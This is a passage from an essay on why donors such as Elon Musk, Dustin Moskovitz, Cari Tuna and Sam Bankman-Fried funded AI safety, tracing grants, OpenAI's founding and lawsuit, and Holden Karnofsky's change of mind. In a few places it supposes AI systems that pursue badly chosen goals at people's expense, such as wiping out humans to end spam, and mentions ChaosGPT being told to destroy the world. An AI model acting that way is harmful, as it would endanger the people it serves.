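On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "worth reading" and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second post, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both posts.

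Musk had already called AI dangerous on television in June, so the book did not start his worry, but it may have given it a clearer form. In June he mentioned the *Terminator* films and had no idea what to do. In October he told a Vanity Fair conference about recursive self-improvement and a superintelligence whose goals might harm people by accident. He said a machine told to get rid of spam email might conclude that the best way was to get rid of humans. The example closely resembles one Bostrom published in 2003, in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything on Earth, including people.

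The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* notes that Musk also recommended *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book on the same danger. Habryka's claim that *Superintelligence* strongly influenced Musk is plausible, but Bostrom's influence is hard to separate from Barrat's, or from that of Musk's two years of conversations with Hassabis and Page.

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, brought AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to a conference in Puerto Rico. It also published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signers included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. On 15 January, the institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million for a worldwide research programme.

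Musk gave his reason in the announcement published that day, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed and was therefore committing the money. The institute repeated this explanation in July in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), writing that seeing such widespread agreement "moved Elon Musk to seed the research program".

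This is the only explanation Musk gave for the gift when he made it, but the letter cannot have convinced him that AI was dangerous. In October 2014 he had already told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that building AI was like "summoning the demon", a far stronger claim than anyone had to accept to sign the letter, as he did. The letter more likely convinced him that there was something to fund. In June he had not known what anyone could do about the danger, but by January leading researchers were calling for work on it and the institute had published a list of research priorities.

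The conversation with Hassabis is the best candidate for what first worried Musk. Reading probably made him more worried, and the letter probably prompted his gift. The evidence for each step is stronger than for the one before, starting with memories of a lunch and ending with a statement printed on the day he gave.

This fits the persuasion argument, with two qualifications. First, Musk said in January that he gave because important researchers agreed, which appeals to their standing more than to any argument about AI. Second, the institute that gathered their signatures also received his money. The announcement came ten days after the conference ended, which is quick for a $10 million commitment, so Musk and the institute may well have discussed money before the letter became public. The institute had good reason to present the gift as a response to a scientific consensus, and a less flattering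 account might have emphasized its fundraising more.

### Where the $10 million went

The institute opened applications on 22 January and planned to award $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. Almost 300 teams applied. AI experts reviewed the initial proposals, and a panel met in late June to choose among the finalists. On 1 July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects.

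Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that. It had followed the process from the start and thought the good proposals deserved more money than was available. It also sent an adviser, Dario Amodei, to the review panel. Amodei had raised doubts on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn four years earlier. Open Philanthropy later reported that he argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round. Ten of them went through, and four won grants. Neither account suggests that Musk chose projects himself.

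Many of the winning projects addressed more practical problems than the "demon" Musk had warned about. Three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that could explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association for AI research, worked on systems that could notice when they were failing in an unfamiliar situation. Other teams studied AI's effects on the economy and human control of autonomous weapons. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) describes a project on legal liability, which would bear on questions such as who gets the ticket when a robot runs a red light.

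People who had long worried about superintelligence also won grants. The largest grant, about $1.5 million or a fifth of the total, went to a joint centre for Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI won a grant to study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, received $49,310, which covered most of the cost of a part-time researcher. By Open Philanthropy's count, eight of the 37 grants went to people or groups within effective altruism.

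Bostrom had written the book that Musk recommended, and he sat on the advisory board of the institute that gave out Musk's money, which looks awkward. But Open Philanthropy's staff watched the panel and thought it had judged proposals on their quality, without undue preference for either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. Open Philanthropy was not neutral, since it was a co-funder with a seat on the panel, but it was frank about the institute's other faults. For instance, it complained that the institute had led it to expect far more very strong proposals than there were.

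The terms of Musk's gift also made it hard to fund shorter projects until Open Philanthropy's money arrived, because his money had to go out at $2 million a year for three years. Reviewers wanted to spread the funds widely, so the institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Some applicants from leading institutions then dropped out despite strong proposals, perhaps because a small grant did not justify a long application. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, is the method behind today's leading AI models, so the gap matters more now than it seemed to then.

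After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme and counted nine projects that seemed promising and unlikely to have gone ahead without it, plus four more that seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Together these made up perhaps a third of the projects. Open Philanthropy thought the eight effective altruist grantees might well have done similar work regardless. It had also become more worried that some academics had presented research they were already doing as work on safety.

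Counting projects may understate the effect. Open Philanthropy called this the first set of grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and hoped it would make the subject more respectable. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, also contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, about adding safety to one of its calls for proposals. But the official did so partly because of the open letter, which predated Musk's gift.

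### OpenAI: safety, Google and $38 million

Musk spent more on his next project, OpenAI. He discussed a new AI laboratory over dinner in the summer of 2015 with Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up programme, and OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December. It announced that its backers had together committed $1 billion.

Musk paid less than a twentieth of that billion. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard his lawsuit against OpenAI, put his donations at about $38 million in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Rent on OpenAI's offices accounted for $12.7 million of this, and most of the rest came in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. Musk claimed in his first lawsuit that he had given over $44 million, according to Michigan Public (2024).

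His complaint also claims that he supplied most of OpenAI's funding in its first several years. If so, the other backers had paid little of what they promised either, and the nonprofit received well under $100 million in that time. The $1 billion was mostly promises, and counting it as AI safety funding also assumes that everything OpenAI did was safety work.

Both of Musk's motives appear in documents from OpenAI's founding. In its account of the undisputed facts, the judge's order quotes the founders' agreement that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". These documents are better evidence than anything Musk said later because they were written in 2015, when nobody was trying to persuade a jury.

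Musk's concern about AI safety was hard to separate from his wish to compete with Google. Isaacson reports that he and Altman discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. They decided on many, because the systems would keep one another in check. If that is right, competing with Google was a way to make AI safer. But somebody who only wanted to beat Google would also have welcomed that conclusion. Both motives appear in Musk's complaint, where he calls artificial general intelligence in Google's hands a particularly acute danger to humanity and, a few lines later, objects that such a system would make competing with Google "nearly impossible".

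Hassabis also feared superintelligence but wanted nearly the opposite arrangement. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he hoped to manage the risk by gathering the best developers in one team. Musk had attended the meeting of DeepMind's safety council in August 2015, when OpenAI was taking shape, and Hassabis felt that Musk had used what he heard there to double-cross him. One of the two men had probably got this fear from the other, yet they disagreed completely about what to build. Something else must have shaped Musk's choice, perhaps his distrust of Page, his theory about competition or his wish to be in charge.

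### What the lawsuit showed about his motives

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'" (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided it was an open-source nonprofit. He also told the court that he could have started OpenAI as a business and chose not to (Quartz, 2026).

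Musk had a strong interest in saying so, since his case depended on his having given to a charity. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had known early on about plans for a profit-making arm and objected only after ChatGPT became famous. The lawyer called this "a tale of two Elons".

On 18 May the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises to him. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival AI business. The proceedings produced useful documents, but no finding about why he gave.

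Some of the documents support Musk. In September 2017, when the other founders were leaning towards a for-profit affiliate, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". After he left the board in February 2018, he still paid almost $10 million towards the office rent. He no longer had a formal say in how OpenAI was run, which makes it harder to argue that he was paying for control.

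Other evidence suggests that Musk wanted control of OpenAI. During the same talks in 2017, he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Metz and colleagues, citing four people familiar with the matter, report that he planned to take the laboratory from Altman and the others and turn it into a commercial operation, and that he quit when they resisted. In an earlier ruling, in March 2025, the judge noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

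Musk's fear of AI was closely tied to his rivalry with DeepMind and Google, as shown by an email from late December 2018 that PC Gamer quotes from the trial exhibits. Musk wrote that without dramatic changes OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google, and added that "unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". He was writing privately, ten months after leaving the board, so he was unlikely to be feigning concern. He also seems to have minded very much that Demis Hassabis, in particular, had that power.

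### xAI and the link between worry and giving

In March 2023 Musk told Isaacson that he needed to focus on making AI safe, and "that's why I'm starting an AI company". He wanted the company, xAI, to write computer code, compete with OpenAI's chatbots and eventually produce a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He thought such an AI would probably want to preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. Isaacson adds that Musk resented being left out of OpenAI after founding and funding it.

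This was hard to reconcile with his testimony three years later. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

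If Musk believed that somebody would build superintelligence whatever he did, he might have thought it safest to build it himself. DeepMind's founders had reasoned in a similar way. So founding xAI in 2023 does not prove that his fear was fake, and it cannot change why he gave money in 2015.

Musk's other dealings in AI make it harder to argue that he gave because he was worried. He had the same worry when he invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it, funded OpenAI, planned to join OpenAI to Tesla and finally started his own company. Most of these moves would have given him influence over powerful AI, and some promised a profit, so a man with the same ambitions and no fear of AI might have made many of them too.

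Worry about AI is by far the most likely explanation for Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, but only one of several for the $38 million that went to OpenAI. Musk received no shares for the gift, and other people chose the projects. The founders of Google's DeepMind had signed the letter that he gave as his reason, so the gift was hardly an attack on Google. He gained some good publicity, but he had plenty of cheaper ways to get that.

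## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: donors whose advisers were persuaded first

Dustin Moskovitz invested in AI for years before he thought it was dangerous. He told Stratechery in October 2025 that he had been investing in it since 2012, and named Vicarious, the start-up that Musk also backed. At the time, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were beginning to give "near" the effective altruism community, where the risk from AI was a major concern. He dismissed that risk as science fiction and assumed that developers would keep a powerful AI on a computer cut off from other networks and turn it off if it caused problems.

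He now thinks those assumptions were foolish. He said developers connect their systems to the internet almost immediately and leave out access controls because that is the easiest way to make an impressive demonstration. He had also assumed that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, but then people wrote ChaosGPT, a program which told a language model to destroy the world.

Moskovitz also doubted that AI would ever become powerful enough to matter. Around the time of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, he thought such systems couldn't do mathematics and would never scale. He called them "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together without understanding them. He later reviewed statements like these and found that he had been completely wrong.

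Moskovitz changed his mind because his predictions failed, which is sensible but isn't quite what the persuasion argument describes. Tallinn read arguments about machines that did not yet exist and found them convincing. Moskovitz heard similar arguments, rejected them, and came round after watching real machines. The arguments may have helped him know what to look for, but he seems to have been persuaded mostly by progress in the technology.

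### Grants that came before the urgency

Moskovitz did not say when he changed his mind, so the best check is to compare his memories with the dates of the grants. Four of Open Philanthropy's early grants on AI stand out:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute's research programme, alongside Musk's gift | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | $5.5 million |
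| 2017 | OpenAI, over three years | $30 million |
| 2019 | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University | $55 million |

The Berkeley grant was Open Philanthropy's largest on AI up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from September 2016 that put the total so far at about $7.5 million. The OpenAI grant followed in 2017, although Patel dates it to 2016 in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a later podcast interview. The $7.5 million total is too small to include an OpenAI grant made before that autumn. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board.

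The four grants total nearly $92 million. Open Philanthropy had committed all of it by early 2019, around the time Moskovitz, by his own account, was still saying that language models would never scale. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper, so he may have kept his doubts for longer than he remembers, or he may have been describing an old opinion in newer words.

This doesn't prove that he thought the danger was imaginary while he was giving the money. He could have doubted that language models would lead to dangerous AI but expected some other method to produce it. He could also have thought the risk was small but worth some money. He stopped calling it "sci-fi" at some point after 2012, and nothing he said rules out that this happened before the first grant in 2015. The premise that concern came before the first grant is therefore unproven in his case.

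Moskovitz's strongest conviction does seem to have come later. In 2025 he stepped down as chief executive of Asana, the work-management software company he had run for 13 years, partly to spend more time on AI safety and pandemic risk. He explained that over the previous five years, which began after all four grants, he had watched AI develop and concluded that he had to focus on it.

Tuna gave a clearer account in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. The interview is undated, but she refers to 2025 as last year, so she gave it in 2026. She said that for most of her time as a donor, her heart was in global health and development. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety, which the couple had funded since 2015, but she "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did".

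Tuna credited her change of mind to years of watching AI progress and "trusting the colleagues who were closest to it", rather than to any single argument. She said that for the early grants, the couple had relied on the judgment of people they trusted, who saw a large and neglected opportunity, and had given them the freedom to act on it.

Tuna says plainly here that the money came before she was fully convinced. *Cari Tuna*, a profile in TIME, likewise dates Open Philanthropy's first donation of more than $1 million on AI risk to 2015, when few people took the threat seriously.

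Tuna was looking back over a decade, and her story could help her organization attract donors. She chairs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025 and would like to attract more of them. Her story shows a donor who did well to trust its staff. But she credited other people with seeing the danger early, which makes her account easier to believe, since a donor who wanted to improve her own reputation would more likely claim that credit herself.

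Funding the cause may also have made the couple care about it. They had spent years hearing from staff who worried about AI, and most people are reluctant to conclude that they wasted $92 million. But the couple's own explanation is enough to account for their concern, because AI progress also alarmed many people who had never donated to the cause.

### Who made the decisions

If neither donor felt much urgency about AI in 2015, someone else must have added it to their list of causes. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, has no staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that when she and Moskovitz started, they had a great deal of money and no fixed ideas about where to give it. Most people advised them to follow their passions, which didn't help them much.

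They turned instead to GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007 after leaving jobs at a hedge fund. The two men had wanted to know which charities would help the most people for the least money, but found that nobody could tell them. Moskovitz and Tuna, who had billions of dollars, had the same question. The project they set up with GiveWell, at first called GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy.

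In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky explained how they divided the work. (Wiblin told listeners that Good Ventures was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which produced the interview.) The first job was to choose causes, which took a couple of years. The staff looked for important problems that other funders neglected and where money could achieve something. For each possible global catastrophe, from asteroids to pandemics, they spoke to a few experts, read a few papers and entered ratings in a spreadsheet. They then looked for people to run the most promising causes, and their choice of causes depended partly on whether they found the right person.

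After that, a programme officer led the work on each cause and proposed the grants. The officer had to write down what was special about a grant, put numerical probabilities on its results, and give the best case against making it. Karnofsky and Tuna then reviewed the proposal and decided whether to approve it. Karnofsky did not mention Moskovitz when he described this routine.

If the same routine applied in 2015, Tuna could have stopped the first AI grants. She and her husband stayed involved in the giving, and in 2024 they withdrew their funding from some causes altogether. But they also delegated a great deal. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had no time to argue his side while running Asana. Karnofsky thought that anyone giving away so much had to delegate. He told Wiblin and Harris that the most important choice for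 a new billionaire donor was who would make the decisions.

On AI, Karnofsky himself mattered most. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of AI safety work, and that the change was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's taking it on. Explaining the first gift therefore requires finding out what convinced him.

### The adviser's case against the Singularity Institute

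Around the time the couple settled on Karnofsky as their adviser, he was arguing publicly against funding the leading AI safety charity. Moskovitz says the couple's philanthropy began in 2012. In May of that year, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long LessWrong post that explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, now called MIRI, and gave three main objections to its argument.

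The first was that the institute's plan would probably end in catastrophe even if everyone carried it out well. The institute wanted to give a superintelligent machine goals that fit what people want. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it had built such a machine and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. He still put the chance of a disaster above 90 per cent. The argument could contain a mistake or rest on the wrong definition of safety. The machine could also have good goals but a false picture of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small error might be fatal, and nobody could test the theory before staking everything on it.

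Karnofsky's second objection developed the Google Maps example he had put to Tallinn a year earlier. He called such programs "tools", as opposed to "agents", which carry out the action they have calculated. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. He thought that almost all existing software worked this way, and that a very intelligent tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent.

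Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore the institute's safety theory too, so better security against such people was the answer. Moskovitz's later observation about AI demonstrations suggests a weakness in this reply. Even developers who aren't hungry for power may prefer systems that act when they could build ones that only give advice, for reasons as ordinary as wanting to impress a customer.

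Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that theories written in 2012 would be useless. Making an AI intelligent might also turn out to be the same job as making it helpful, since programmers often judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

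He was equally critical of the organisation. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He thought its staff believed themselves unusually rational without having achieved enough to show it. He was also unimpressed by its endorsements. Supporters had cited Peter Thiel, but Karnofsky had never seen Thiel publicly agree with the institute's specific views, and guessed from Thiel's speeches that he disagreed with them. He thought Thiel might be giving because of the annual Singularity Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology in general. This is an outsider's guess, but it adds to the doubt about whether fear of AI motivated Thiel, the institute's largest early donor.

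Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating, but he didn't dismiss the danger of AI. Two years earlier, in a post on the charity evaluator's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he had written that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. In the 2012 post he called preventing global catastrophes a relatively promising cause and said GiveWell Labs planned to look into it.

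This history counts against the claim that the couple set out to build a movement around AI. If they had, they could have looked for an adviser in the institute's circle. Instead, they chose a man who thought the institute's work would increase the risk of human extinction, if it had any effect.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky described his change of mind at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016). He had first come across the idea in 2007, through a circle that included Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and the researcher Carl Shulman. He found it fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it, so he looked at who else believed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise.

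For years that absence was his main reason for doubt. He reasoned that such an important subject must have experts, and that if they kept quiet, they probably had strong arguments against the worry and hadn't bothered to engage. His distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at one of those arguments.

In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in AI. He began to suspect that the experts had no hidden arguments against taking AI risk seriously. His friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a definite reason to reject it. He was still testing MIRI. In a conversation that October, he asked its staff, "What exactly is Paul doing?" (Open Philanthropy, 2013). They answered that Paul, almost certainly the young theorist Paul Christiano, was developing some mathematics from a MIRI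 workshop.

GiveWell began investigating AI risk in January 2014. In June, Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to find out whether so few people worked on the problem because there were good grounds for confidence, or because others were neglecting useful work. He guessed that they were neglecting it, and said he hoped to make the cause a priority if he was right. This is important evidence because he wrote it about a year before the first grant, rather than recalling it afterwards.

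The biggest change came that summer with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, who had co-written a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms he read weak, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his own about tools and agents.

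He had already heard most of Bostrom's arguments and rejected them. He changed his mind when his prediction about how experts would respond to them turned out to be wrong, so the arguments did not persuade him in the ordinary sense. Moskovitz later changed his mind in a similar way, after his predictions about machines failed.

Karnofsky then paused the investigation until after the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where he planned to send representatives. Reports from the conference convinced him that he had been wrong about hidden counterarguments. Unlike Musk, he didn't treat the open letter that followed as clear support for the cause, because it was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's argument.

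GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which set out the investigation's findings that August, still treats the letter as a reason for concern, whatever its signers meant. It reasons that if they really meant to support research on losing control of AI, the problem should be taken more seriously, and if they didn't, they had not engaged with the question, which was also concerning. This can't be right as evidence that AI is dangerous, because the same letter can't make the danger more likely both if its signers meant this and if they didn't. The reasoning makes better sense as advice to a donor, since extra money may achieve more when the people best placed to examine a problem aren't examining it, however likely the problem is.

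GiveWell had also looked hard for opponents. Its staff approached senior computer scientists and read an online debate about Bostrom's book. They concluded that many of the critics had missed the best arguments, for instance by discussing conscious machines with hostile emotions instead of machines that pursue a badly chosen goal. They also listed their own uncertainties, including how soon advanced AI would come and whether it would be an agent.

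Progress in AI also influenced Karnofsky. He learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. These methods might make it easier to build an agent than a tool, and might make it very hard to see how a system reached its decisions, so two hopes he had relied on in 2012 now seemed less secure.

### The people around the adviser

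Karnofsky also changed his mind about the people who had warned him of the danger. He had thought they drew extraordinary conclusions from thin arguments. After spending more time with effective altruists, he decided that at least some of them had carefully studied the practical and philosophical details, and he singled out Shulman's reasoning. He also considered whether his new friends had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and then joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky admitted that his changing social circle had played a part, though "a relatively minor one".

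That may be true, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them. By August 2015 some of the staff and advisers also came from the field they were assessing. Luke Muehlhauser, by then a research analyst at GiveWell, had run the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it. He had read a draft of the criticism and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered. The scientific advisers were Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey, another researcher concerned about AI risk, to map the field.

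Not all of them repeated MIRI's case. Amodei suggested that one of the most neglected dangers was a country using advanced AI for military advantage, which might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. The organisations most active in the field had paid less attention to this danger.

*Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), an Open Philanthropy summary dated 2 May, describes a conversation about how a donor's money would affect the field. Christiano, by then a doctoral student at Berkeley, believed that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for it, but that other effects, such as using AI to deal with other threats to humanity, might make up for this. He was very unsure whether the net effect would be good or bad.

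He was more confident about the effect of a new funder. He thought that if a donor who cared about safety began funding AI work, the risk would probably fall even if some of that work sped AI up, because the donor might push the field towards safety. He also favoured general improvements such as bringing in more talented researchers, which would help projects across the field, including those on safety.

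The OpenAI grant two years later fits this reasoning closely. OpenAI was building more capable AI, and a funder with a board seat might have made it more careful. One conversation is not enough to establish why Open Philanthropy made the grant, and Christiano and Amodei were working at OpenAI by then, so they were not distant observers. Moskovitz told Stratechery that even research aimed directly at safety can help people build more dangerous systems, and that he still doesn't feel he has resolved this problem.

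Christiano advised a funder on the assumption that its money could change the direction of AI research. So at least one of the people whose ideas reached the donors' adviser expected the money to have effects of its own, which bears on what the persuasion argument can prove.

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the danger was real, but he was unsure whether AI safety still needed the couple's money. Musk had just given $10 million, and the events that had convinced Karnofsky might have convinced other donors too. Over the following year he studied the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, commissioned Dewey's survey, and came to think powerful AI might arrive sooner than he had expected. All of this made the cause look better to him. On 6 May 2016 he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year.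 He gave his reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he called it a larger "bet" than any of Open Philanthropy's other main causes, though not necessarily in money.

Karnofsky's later memories differ a little from what he wrote at the time. When Patel asked what had changed since 2014, he said that more than half the answer was that he had kept thinking about the subject, and that most of the rest was progress in AI. He also recalled that his main objection in 2014 had been that the idea sounded crazy. In 2016 he had denied that this was his conscious reason, though he allowed that it might have influenced him. The two accounts cover different years and could both be mostly true. Still, his emphasis shifted within a few years even though he had written down his reasons carefully, so the recollections of donors who wrote nothing down deserve more caution.

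### Believing in the risk or trusting the adviser

The persuasion argument holds that reading and conversation convinced the donors themselves of the risk. The evidence for this is weak for Moskovitz and Tuna, the field's largest donors, who may only have come to trust advisers who believed in it. Tuna has said that she lacked the urgency her colleagues felt, and nothing shows that Moskovitz felt it when the grants began.

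The argument is much stronger when applied to Karnofsky instead of the donors. He first heard of the danger from people who already worried about it. He published his doubts, spent several years looking for counterarguments, and wrote in 2014 that he was leaning towards the cause, before any of the grants. In some respects he left a better record of how he changed his mind than Tallinn did. He also had little to gain, since he already advised the couple and could have spent their fortune on malaria or prison reform without surprising anyone.

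However, this version needs a further step, because Karnofsky's conviction would have led to no grants if the couple had not trusted him. He had made his name at GiveWell, which looked for charities with strong evidence behind them and published its research so that donors could check it. Open Philanthropy takes large risks on work that may not produce results for decades, and Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that the two organisations have, in some ways, opposite philosophies. Skill in judging studies of mosquito nets is only weak evidence of good judgment about superintelligence. The couple may have had other reasons to trust him by 2015, after several years of working together, but he had almost no record on AI for them to check.

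Defenders can reply that choosing such an adviser was itself a response to ideas. Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to help as many people as possible with their money, and they looked for people who took that aim seriously instead of settling for the usual advice to follow their passions. The aim also gave them a reason to accept unfamiliar causes, since the most neglected problems are often ones that donors don't naturally care about. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the people with the deepest understanding should set the direction, even when it felt less intuitive to her. On this view, ideas caused the gift by leading the couple to Karnofsky and then leading Karnofsky to AI.

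The reply is right about where the money came from, but anyone who makes it also concedes that very few people had to be convinced, which critics who call the field top-down can fairly point out. If AI researchers had raised the strong objections to *Superintelligence* that Karnofsky expected, the couple would probably have funded little or no AI safety in 2015, even with the same ideas about giving and the same adviser. Those ideas made them willing to follow his advice and fund an unusual cause, but his judgment of how experts had received the book did much to decide which cause they funded.

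Some of the people who convinced Karnofsky also received money soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute held the conference in Puerto Rico and got the first grant that year. Karnofsky had been impressed that Russell agreed with Bostrom, and Russell's centre got the largest grant of 2016. MIRI also received grants. So few people worked on the subject that a funder could hardly have avoided this, but it made honest criticism harder to get. Karnofsky told both Wiblin and Harris the old joke that philanthropists never tell a bad joke again, because everyone laughs. He had done much of his search for counterarguments before he had AI grants to offer. After 2016, researchers who thought the whole cause was mistaken had a financial reason not to say so.

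The donors have since come to share their adviser's view. Both now describe the danger as urgent, and Moskovitz wants time to argue with the programme officers himself. Their current gifts may well come from their own conviction, but that conviction cannot explain why the grants began.

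## Donors who held the ideas before they were rich: Sam Bankman-Fried and Anthropic's founders

Sam Bankman-Fried decided as a student to get rich so he could give to charity, and some of Anthropic's founders wrote about the dangers of AI years before they started the company. Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, were billionaires before they had settled views about giving or AI.

Sam Bankman-Fried and Anthropic's founders should be the best cases for the persuasion argument because they held the ideas before they were rich. Funding a cause can make a donor fond of it, but that can't explain a belief the donor held before having money to give. The early belief must still have been about AI, however, because a general wish to do good with money could just as easily lead to funding malaria nets or hen welfare.

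### Bankman-Fried's route to giving

Bankman-Fried was studying physics at MIT in 2012 when he had lunch with William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. MacAskill was promoting earning to give, the idea that some people can do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of their income than by working for a charity. He later told the political theorist Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that charities are short of money, so a donor in finance can pay for several people who are better at charity work than the donor would be. MacAskill thought anyone earning that much should consider giving away half or more.

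As a student, Bankman-Fried already wanted to do good. He had grown up with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and had become a vegan. His first cause was the suffering of farmed animals. When he asked animal charities whether they would prefer his time or his money, they chose money. After graduating in 2014, he joined the trading firm Jane Street and reportedly gave away about half his salary, much of it to animal charities and effective altruist groups. He founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019.

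MacAskill therefore seems to have changed how Bankman-Fried planned to do good more than whether he wanted to. But MacAskill was also recruiting, and persuading a gifted student to earn to give is a kind of fundraising, even if the money takes years to arrive. He had helped to found organisations that depended on donors, and Bankman-Fried later supported some of the movement's groups.

AI hardly appears in accounts of Bankman-Fried's early donations. The first clear evidence of a major commitment is from February 2022, when the FTX Future Fund opened with AI at the top of its list of interests. By then he was worth more than $20 billion on paper. He had probably known the arguments about AI risk for years, since effective altruists discussed them constantly, but that doesn't mean he acted on them.

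The belief Bankman-Fried held before he was rich was about giving, and it doesn't by itself explain why AI safety received any of his money. In this respect he resembles Tuna more than Tallinn. His commitment to doing the most good led him to people who worried about AI, and he gave them money to distribute. Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's former housemate, ran the Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it.

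### The Future Fund and the doubts about its donor

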